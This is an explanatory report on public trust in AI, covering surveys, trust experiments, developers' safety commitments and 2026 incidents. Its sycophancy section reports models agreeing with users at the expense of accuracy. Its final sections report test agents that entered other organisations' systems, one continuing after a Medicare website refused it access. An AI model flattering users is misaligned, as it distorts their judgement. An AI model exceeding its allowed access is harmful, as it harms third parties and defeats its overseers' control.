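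A general outlook could also produce both answers. Some people may be inclined to think well of technology, companies and governments alike, or simply to agree with survey statements. If this inclination had a correlation of .82 with each answer, and nothing else connected the two, the answers would have a correlation of .82 × .82, or about .67, with each other, even though regulation had no effect on trust. A correlation of .82 is very high, so a general outlook probably isn't the whole explanation, but one with weaker correlations could still account for much of the association.

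Most people who call AI regulation adequate aren't judging particular laws. Of all respondents, 83% said they knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet 43% thought the existing rules and safeguards adequate. At least a quarter of respondents therefore approved of rules they had never heard of. Their approval may be reasonable, since diners rely in the same way on a hygiene code they have never read, but it means that a new law is unlikely to change trust unless people notice it or its effects.

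The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, shortly before the survey, but people in the countries it governs were no more likely than people in other advanced economies to know of any AI regulation or think it adequate. The Act's first obligations only applied from February 2025, after the survey ended, so this is a small test of the effect of passing a law before it is enforced.

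Changes over time are more informative. Gillespie's team had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. By the end of 2024, the share willing to rely on AI systems had fallen from 52% to 43%, while the average rating of regulation hadn't changed. In South Korea that rating rose from 3.4 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, but willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1. Across the 17 countries, changes in the two published averages have a correlation of only about .3, which could easily be chance with so few countries. This is a crude test because the averages are rounded and each year's respondents were different. Still, perceived regulation can't explain the overall fall in trust if it didn't change. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that people were learning AI's limitations by using it.

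### Whose interests AI serves

The Melbourne researchers also asked how much confidence people have in different organisations to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. In advanced economies, at least 78% had moderate or high confidence in universities and healthcare institutions, but only 64% did in big technology companies and 58% in their government. Respondents are unlikely to think universities are better than Google at building AI, so their lower confidence in the companies must come from doubts about something other than ability.

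Americans were more negative in Quinnipiac University's telephone poll of 1,397 adults, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 5% believed that AI development is led by organisations that represent their interests, while 47% believed it is led by organisations that don't, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Respondents could also say that they didn't know enough about it (Quinnipiac University, 2026), which probably accounts for most of the remaining 48%. Among those with an opinion, nine in ten thought that the organisations leading AI development don't represent them.

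This is about as low as a measure of perceived benevolence could go, though the wording sets a demanding standard. People expect a politician or a trade union to represent their interests, but few would say that a car manufacturer does, even if they trust its brakes.

Americans' opinion of AI worsened over a year in which their trust in its accuracy barely changed. In Quinnipiac University (2025), 22% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, and a year later 21% did. Over the same period, the share who said AI does more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

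One question in the 2026 poll came close to separating accuracy from other concerns. It asked how people would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than a human doctor. 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only the human, and 3% wanted only the AI. Some respondents may not have believed the premise, and wanting a second reader is sensible if the two make different mistakes. But others may want someone who can be held responsible, which greater accuracy doesn't provide.

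### What people write when nobody asks them

Survey respondents tend to worry about every risk they are shown. In the Melbourne study, between 68% and 85% were at least moderately concerned about each of the thirteen risks listed. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by studying what people wrote unprompted, using about 230,000 posts on generative AI from 39 Reddit forums. The posts date from between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2025.

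Paid annotators read 2,690 of the posts and marked whether each one expressed trust, distrust, both or neither. Five people read each post, and the researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three agreed. They then tested several AI models on some of these posts and had the best one, GPT-5.1, label the entire collection. It classified 31% of posts as trust, 26% as distrust, 1% as both and the rest as neither.

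The labels are only moderately reliable. The annotators agreed with a kappa of .42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.1 was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it matched the annotators' majority, and it got .89 for "distrust" and .84 for "trust", but .60 for "neither" and .24 for "both". Those scores are probably too high, because the researchers had discarded the posts that divided the annotators most.

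Pessianzadeh and colleagues' finding that trust outweighs distrust on Reddit is also uncertain. Among the posts that humans labelled, distrust posts outnumbered trust posts by 979 to 812. Some of the examples also suggest that the annotators were labelling satisfaction rather than trust. In one "distrust" post, a user complains that GPT-4 has become slow and keeps failing with an error, and in a "trust" post, a user enjoys having ChatGPT explain technical matters as if to a medieval noble.

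Subject to those cautions, the complaints are mainly about performance. Annotators judged 1,046 posts to express distrust, alone or alongside trust. A majority of annotators saw unreliability in 689 of these posts, incompetence in 563, dishonesty in 156 and malevolence in 60. Personal experience was by far the most common basis for both trust and distrust. Opinions about the companies responsible for AI came up more often in distrustful posts than in trusting ones, though much less often than personal experience.

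The researchers also had GPT-5.1 infer what kind of person wrote each post. Software developers, academics and business leaders expressed more trust than distrust, while AI ethicists and the general public leaned towards distrust. Journalists lean towards distrust in the paper's results but towards trust in its discussion, so the paper doesn't support a conclusion about them.

These findings seem to contradict the surveys, in which people doubt AI's safety and ethics more than its ability. They differ partly because Reddit's users are younger and keener on technology than the public, and people who post about ChatGPT have usually used it recently. Users also see errors for themselves but not what a company does with their data, so they may worry about the company's motives only when something prompts them to.

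### Comparing the explanations

Mayer and colleagues' account of trust helps to sort the usual explanations for distrust. Some explanations are about ability (whether AI works or anyone can control it). Others are about benevolence (whose interests it serves) or integrity (whether the companies are honest).

| Explanation | What people doubt | How common the concern is |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | The model's ability | 77% concerned about inaccurate outcomes (Gillespie and colleagues) |
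| Job loss | Whose interests AI serves | 80% concerned (Gillespie and colleagues) |
| Privacy | The companies' interests and honesty | 82% concerned about losing privacy or intellectual property (Gillespie and colleagues) |
| Spillover from social media | The companies' interests and honesty | No direct measure |
| Weak government | Regulators' ability or will to act | 74% of Americans say government does too little (The Decoder) |
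| Developers' warnings of catastrophe | Anyone's ability to control AI | No direct measure |
| Ignorance | Nothing in particular | 48% report limited knowledge of AI (Gillespie and colleagues) |

Errors are a good explanation for why people distrust what chatbots tell them. Among people who had experience with the kind of AI they were asked about, 54% had personally experienced or observed inaccurate results. This distrust may well be deserved. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll, most Americans said they trusted AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, found this reassuring and called it "a healthy amount of skepticism". But errors don't easily explain why Americans turned against AI over the following year, because their opinion of its accuracy stayed the same.

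Job loss fits the timing in the United States much better. This fear is about people's interests rather than AI's ability, since AI can only replace workers if it does their work well enough. Most people seem to fear for others more than for themselves. In the United States, 69% of workers weren't worried that AI would make their own job obsolete. Job loss explains differences between countries poorly. People in emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced economies to have experienced or observed job losses from AI (46% against 34%), yet they trusted AI more.

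Privacy is a common concern in polls, but it does not seem to be the main reason people distrust AI. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that American voters thought AI hurts privacy more than it helps by 63% to 13%, a wider margin than the 56% to 21% for job creation. In the Melbourne study, people most often said that they would trust an AI system more if they could opt out of having their data used (86%). Yet the same respondents were more willing to share information with AI than to rely on its output. For healthcare AI, 57% were willing to share information and 48% were willing to rely on the output. If fear of losing control of their data were the main obstacle, they should be less willing to share information than to rely on the output.

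Distrust of social media may have spread to AI, because some of the same companies are involved and people remember what happened to their data. The polls already described fit this idea only loosely. American voters dislike Meta, but they also dislike Anthropic, which has no social network, and they like Google, which owns YouTube. Gillespie and colleagues asked about Apple, Meta, Google and OpenAI together as "big technology companies", so their results can't be used to test this explanation. A proper test would check whether, among people equally suspicious of business in general, those who distrust Meta over social media are also more suspicious of OpenAI.

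Catastrophe isn't among the thirteen risks in the Melbourne study either, so its weight for risks can't be used to estimate the effect of developers' warnings. Even the direction of that effect is hard to predict. A company that says its technology could be disastrous gives people a reason to fear the technology, and perhaps to ask why the company is building it. But the admission is against the company's commercial interest, which could make the company seem more honest. The warnings might therefore lower trust in the models and raise trust in the developer that issued them.

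### Does ignorance explain distrust?

Public ignorance of AI would be the most convenient explanation for AI companies, because the remedy would be to educate people rather than change anything the companies do. The evidence for it looks strong at first. People with AI training are almost twice as likely to trust AI as those without. In the country averages that Gillespie and colleagues published, the correlation between self-rated knowledge of AI and trust in it is about .88, and it is still about .79 among the 30 advanced economies alone.

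Much of the link between knowledge and trust probably has other causes. People who like AI are more likely to sign up for a course on it. High earners are also more likely to have had some AI training (70%, compared with 18% of low earners), and they may trust AI because they expect to gain from it. The knowledge scores are self-rated, so a country where people rate everything generously will score high on both knowledge and trust. Once the statistical model takes the other drivers of trust into account, knowledge has a weight of only .11. Some countries also don't fit the pattern. Hungarians and Finns rate their knowledge equally low, at 2.2 out of 5, but average trust is 4.1 out of 7 in Hungary and 3.2 in Finland.

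The idea that people distrust AI because they know little about it fits changes over time worst. Self-rated knowledge of AI rose most in Estonia and Brazil between 2022 and 2024, but willingness to rely on AI barely changed in Estonia and dropped from 5.0 to 4.4 in Brazil, one of the largest falls among the 17 countries. In the 2026 Quinnipiac poll of Americans, Gen Z reported the most familiarity with AI tools, but 81% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers.

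Ignorance better explains a lack of trust in AI companies than active distrust of them. More information would give people good grounds for trust only if it were accurate and reflected well on the company.

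## What changes trust: controlled experiments

A survey can't settle whether belief in regulation makes people trust AI or trust in AI makes them content with regulation. Experiments are better at this because researchers assign people at random to different treatments, so a large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the treatment. But the conditions are less realistic than ordinary use, since participants usually spend a few minutes with a system and have at most a few dollars at stake.

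### Seeing a machine make mistakes

Two well-known papers from before ChatGPT seem to conflict. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people abandon a forecasting model after seeing it err. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people follow advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than from other people.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with 2,367 participants, who either predicted how well business students had done or ranked US states by number of airline passengers. In four of the studies, some participants first saw the results of a statistical model's practice forecasts, some saw a human's results (usually their own), some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus.

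The model did better than the humans in every study, and on the airline task the humans' average error was nearly twice as large. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Even those who had just watched the model beat the human were less likely to bet on it, though in one study the difference for them could have been chance. In the first study, seeing the model's results lowered average confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies.

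Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. Participants in the first study earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model would have earned $1.78 over ten forecasts, which means more than eight in ten missed that range. The researchers had described the model as sophisticated, so participants probably expected better. But they were wrong to bet on the human, who would have earned $1.38.

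In the simplest of Logg's experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that it was 163 pounds, and guessed again. The researchers told some that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was the averaging. The experiment measured how far people moved towards the advice:

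weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

When Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a weight, those who thought the advice they received came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it on average, for example from 143 pounds to 152 when the advice was 163. Those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. The gap is 0.42 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It was similar when people predicted songs' positions in the charts (37% against 21%) and whether two strangers would like each other (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mostly through a society for the study of judgment, to predict the result about strangers. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

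Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback on whether the advice was right, which largely explains the apparent conflict. Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model's results also chose it more often than they chose the human. People seem to begin with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. The alternative also matters. In Logg's later experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to give up their own judgement rather than a stranger's. Professionals who regularly make forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

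In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Letting people adjust forecasts can therefore increase reliance on an algorithm without improving it.

Later reviews confirm that context matters more than any general attitude to machines. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, as in predicting a product's sales (MIT Sloan's example). Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled two decades of experiments on 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was smaller in more realistic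 studies and close to zero in the most recent years. Responses improved most on questions about AI's performance and competence. This is compatible with the surveys, in which many people think AI works but distrust the companies that develop it.

### Admitting to the use of AI

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people and firms lost trust when they disclosed using AI for a piece of work, although companies and governments often assume that openness earns trust. The study included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*. The university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic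 designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it.

The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, because using AI seems to break an expectation about how such work should be done. Glessmer (2025), an academic, notes in a blog post on the paper that people had less trust in someone who admitted using AI than in an AI doing the same task by itself. If so, a low opinion of AI can't fully explain the penalty.

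Someone who cares only about being trusted may do better to hide their AI use, even though people who are found out lose more trust than people who admit it. Suppose that admitting AI use lowers trust by 16 points and being found out lowers it by 24 (the second figure is invented). Staying silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of being found out is below two-thirds. A disclosure rule changes this calculation only if enforcement catches most of the people who break it.

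These findings probably don't apply very far to developers. A student who hears that a chatbot graded her essay learns something about how carefully her professor read it, and may have good reason to trust him less. People already know that OpenAI makes AI. If the company publishes a model's test results, they learn about the model's quality and the company's candour, which these experiments didn't test. Even for AI use, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news articles that disclosed it in varying detail, found that only some kinds of disclosure lowered readers' trust.

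### Explanations and expressed confidence

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether these explanations help people judge which answers to believe. Each of 301 American participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, which covered subjects such as physics, and a version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

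The researchers used two measures to compare these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

- **Calibration** is how closely confidence matches accuracy. The researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If people are 90% confident in a band where 60% of the answers are right, its gap is 30 points.
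- **Discrimination** is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random. How often does the right one get the higher confidence? Guesswork would achieve 50%.

People did worse than the models on both. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' confidence was higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs, compared with only 59% to 60% for people's confidence.

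The study's design partly explains the overconfidence. The researchers chose questions that spread across all levels of the models' confidence, so difficult ones were over-represented and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident even if they read each explanation sensibly. But the design doesn't explain why participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, since someone who expects too much of every answer can still rate the right ones higher.

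In a further experiment with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. That difference could be due to chance. The extra words raised confidence much as the polished interface did for Jacovi and Miller's imaginary doctor.

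Expressions of doubt were more useful. People lowered their estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure", which is appropriate if the model's confidence is low. To test the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the responses in which the two already matched. People's calibration and discrimination were both better in this subset. UC Irvine (2025) announced that developers could train models to give explanations of this kind. This is plausible, but the study only selected from existing responses and did not train any models.

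Better judgement of the model still didn't lead to better answers. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell to some extent when an answer was doubtful, but they had no better answer to give. Outside an experiment they could look it up or ask someone, so honest expressions of doubt may be more useful in ordinary life than they were here.

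GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are out of date, and newer models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. That should reduce overconfidence, because users' high confidence is more often justified. But it won't necessarily improve discrimination, because rare errors in fluent, detailed answers may be harder to notice, particularly for users who are no longer in the habit of checking.

### Models that agree with the user

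Developers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied it in advice about quarrels. They first gave 11 models Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and readers had voted that they were. On average, the models told 51% of these posters that they were not in the wrong.

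Two experiments then tested the effect on people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a response that either took their side or agreed with Reddit's verdict. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined quarrels were larger, at 62% and 28%.

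In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. No outsider had judged who was to blame in the real quarrels, so some of the people the chatbot supported may have been in the right. But the experiments assigned the chatbots at random, so the difference in trust is unlikely to come from one group having behaved better. People trusted the sycophantic model more because it took their side, which it would have done whoever was to blame.

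Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, because people come back to models that please them. Developers also use people's ratings of responses to train models. If raters prefer agreement, training will produce more agreeable responses, and the ratings will go up.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) is relevant to whether people would trust a model less for refusing to change its answer. Naveed and Fain gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions and tested how each version answered general-knowledge questions. They then asked it a different set of questions and had a simulated user repeatedly press for a wrong answer.

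| Version | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 53% | 82% |
| Default, with no special instructions | 54% | 60% |
| Told to be supportive and disagree gently | 54% | 45% |
| Told to agree even at the cost of accuracy | 54% | 9% |

The columns come from different tests, so values can be compared only within a column. All four versions had about the same amount of knowledge, but they differed greatly in whether their answers stayed within it.

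Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 Americans to discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one version each. Participants rated the accurate version 3.73 out of 5 for trust on average, and the default version 4.26. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.52 points, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. Participants also found the accurate version less respectful and satisfying than any other version. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the default, perhaps because the default already agreed with users most of the time.

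The experiment suggests that the version most likely to stick to a correct answer can earn less trust from people who have no way of knowing that it does so. It doesn't show that people prefer a less accurate model. Whether a four-day week should be standard has no correct answer, so participants never saw how accurate each version was. The instructions also changed the model's tone along with its readiness to disagree, and people may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

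More flattery doesn't always bring more trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, a model that shifted towards the user's opinions gained trust if its manner was neutral and it paid no compliments, because the agreement seemed authentic. Obvious flattery may put people on their guard, and if so, subtle flattery is the greater risk. People may also not notice how flattery affects them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence.

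### Test results, labels and regulation

People could learn things about a model from an independent test that they can't learn from its manner. The closest experimental evidence comes from medicine. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-analysed data from Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) and found that people clearly preferred an AI medical provider when it had a better record than the human one. They preferred the human only when they learned that the two had performed equally well. The 2019 paper had claimed that people always prefer the human.

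Evidence of performance can therefore change people's minds, at least if they believe it. These participants learned about the AI's record from the researchers. Real patients would have to rely on a company's claim, a regulator's approval or a seal on a website, and they might discount any of these. None of the experiments described so far randomised whether people saw a certification label or believed that a law covered the system, so they don't show whether either produces trust.

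Researchers can test labels with a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between imaginary products whose features vary at random. A product might have a well-known or unknown developer, a high or low price, and a seal from an outside tester or none. Researchers measure the seal's effect by how much more often people choose products that have it.

That would show whether a label sells a product, but not whether the trust it creates is justified. Logg's participants gave the same number 50% more weight because they thought an algorithm had produced it, and an official-looking seal might have a similar effect even if nobody had tested the product. A better experiment would also vary the strength of the test behind the seal. Some participants would learn that the tester passes 20% of unsafe models, and others that it passes 80%. If both groups trusted the product equally, their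 trust would not depend on how well the test catches unsafe models.

### Distrusting a system and relying on it

Chatbot use has grown in the United States while confidence in AI companies has stayed low. Both can be true because trust and reliance are different. A person can distrust OpenAI's motives and still accept a soup recipe from ChatGPT, because the company has nothing to gain from giving her a bad one. Or she may check everything ChatGPT tells her, and so rely on it much less than her hours of use suggest.

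People also rely on sources they rate poorly when they have nothing better. Someone who thinks a model has a 55% chance of answering an exam question correctly should still use its answer every time if her own chance is 35%. She could truthfully report doubts about the model in a survey while relying on it completely.

People can also express more trust in AI than they act on. Among Dietvorst's participants who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model's results. Logg and colleagues warn that people may endorse an adviser and then fail to act on the advice. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* coded whether each study had measured an attitude or a behaviour, and found that where people preferred AI, the preference was stronger in attitudes. Chatbot users who distrust AI companies show the opposite pattern, expressing less trust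 than their behaviour suggests, so there is no fixed rule for converting one measure into the other.

Researchers therefore need to measure stated trust and behaviour separately, and to recognise which one their data show. Betting real money and revising an estimate are behaviour. The Melbourne survey asked about "willingness to rely on AI", which is a stated intention. Cheng and colleagues also measured stated intentions when they looked at willingness to return to a chatbot or apologise after a quarrel. Stated trust is still worth measuring, since it may affect how people vote on AI regulation even if they keep using the products.

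Neither measure shows over-reliance, which means acting on a system's output more than its quality justifies. Detecting it requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In the example below, where all figures are invented, a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user can accept or ignore each of them.

| What the user sees | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
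|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Long, confident explanations | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Honest expressions of doubt | 72 | 6 | 92% |

Long, confident explanations raise the number of answers she accepts from 60 to 90, and a developer that measured only reliance would call this a success. She gains 24 right answers and 6 wrong ones. If acting on a wrong answer does her more than four times as much harm as a right one does good, as could easily happen with medicines, she is worse off. With honest expressions of doubt she accepts only 78 answers, but this version is the best of the three for her.

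Trust can rise when the model hasn't changed, as it did with longer explanations, or when its advice gets worse, as it did with sycophancy in the imagined quarrels. It can also fall for good reasons, as it did when Dietvorst's participants saw how often the model was wrong. A developer or government that reports growing trust in AI hasn't shown that AI has become more trustworthy, and a campaign to raise trust may succeed in ways that expose people to more harm. Evidence of success would have to include the model's error rate on the tasks people trust it with, and whether their trust changes when the error rate does.

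## The developers' record: promises, secrecy and incidents

Whether a developer deserves distrust depends on what it has done, though people can trust or distrust it for unrelated reasons. Its record of keeping promises and being candid about failures is evidence about what Mayer and colleagues called integrity. Accidents are mainly evidence about its ability.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of flaws, protect the models from theft, and report what the models could and couldn't do. The White House didn't set up any way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

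Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether companies had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one they found enough evidence for in what it had published about itself by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while the average was 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

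A low score doesn't mean that a company broke its word, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that kept the other seven without publicly reporting it would have scored badly. The high average for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, 92%, also means little, because half of the companies make neither and got their points automatically. Wang and colleagues give two different averages, 17% and 22.9%, for protecting model weights, the numerical settings a thief would need to copy a model. Only the lower figure is possible, because eleven companies scored zero on this and none got full marks.

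The individual indicators are more informative than the totals.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence of it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Reporting what their models can do | 16 |
| Reporting uses their models aren't suited to | 15 |
| Sharing safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Testing for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
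| Watching for insiders who might steal a model | 1 |
| Helping citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. There is less evidence that companies kept promises with less commercial appeal. Secrecy may explain some of this, since a company has good reason not to describe how it monitors its own staff. Secrecy can't explain the zero score for helping citizens, because work to educate the public has to be public. But the commitments were vague, and a company could fairly disagree with the researchers about what should have counted.

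### Promises that become expensive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make money for investors. It added a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit kept control but holds only about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had some power to defend this part of the original promise.

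Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After journalists published the terms, Sam Altman apologised and dropped them, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. If former employees risk losing money by complaining, their silence is no evidence that a company behaves well. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that such a clause exists.

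The best-known case of a developer withdrawing a promise comes from the same document. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, describing it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy required Anthropic to pause if its models became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge.

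Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of all its rivals with a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and it can't yet make a strong case that the risks are under control. It also promises to delay if every rival with such a model can make that case and Anthropic hasn't matched their precautions. It makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

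Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might not be able to implement the strongest safeguards. It also argued that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

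It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its word. It changed the policy openly, kept its existing safeguards, and says it made the change before its models reached the levels that would have required much stronger ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the pledge always had an escape clause, which from 2024 allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. But they also say that many people thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the commitments broken.

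The change shows that the pledge was a weak assurance. A promise to stop matters only when stopping is expensive, and it was predictable in 2023 that competition would make it so. Williams and Freund nevertheless prefer an honest withdrawal to a pledge that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. A promise that a company enforces on itself can make it less candid, because as long as crossing a threshold meant a costly pause, Anthropic had a reason to say that its models hadn't crossed it.

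In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than firm commitments. It has met at least one of these goals early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had until January 2027 to become at least as good as the outside testers it pays at finding ways round its own weapons safeguards, and it met that goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

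### Agents outside their test environments

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In 2026, several developers found that agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computer systems. The table draws on KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* and, for the Australian case, on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

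| Developer | What its agents entered | How the news came out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked |
| OpenAI | An Australian government website with Medicare statistics, in June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, and the prime minister announced it two weeks later |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
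| Anthropic | Three organisations that it didn't name | Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and announced them on 30 July |
| Meta | Another company | Meta blamed a mistake in the set-up of a test by a contractor |

Tests exist to find dangerous behaviour, so a developer that finds some has not necessarily failed. But tests should also keep that behaviour away from other people's computers, and these didn't. Four leading companies had the same sort of failure within a few months, which suggests that the industry's ordinary precautions were inadequate rather than that one company was unusually careless.

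Break-ins seem to be rare relative to the number of tests. Anthropic found three affected organisations in 141,000 runs. But developers run so many tests that rare failures add up. OpenAI's later search of its own records covered "billions" of training and test runs. At a hypothetical rate of one break-in per ten million runs, two billion runs would produce 200.

The known harm has been limited. The Medicare website held statistics rather than patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", referring to what the agent took, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The incident still raises concern about competence because the agent carried on after the website refused it access, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time.

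The number of announcements depends on how hard developers look as well as on how often their agents misbehave, so the headlines from July onwards don't show that agents were behaving worse each month. OpenAI searched its old records for similar behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face. Google's cases happened in May and OpenAI's Medicare case in June, but they all became public in September.

### How long people waited to hear

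The Medicare case is unusually well documented because the Australian government published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. The agent, which was researching medical spending for an internal test, got into the website early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days after that.

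OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking billions of records takes time, but OpenAI could have told the agency about the possible break-in before it finished. It also sent its warning to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, rather than contacting the government directly, and nobody there saw the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about both the delay and the way OpenAI gave the warning.

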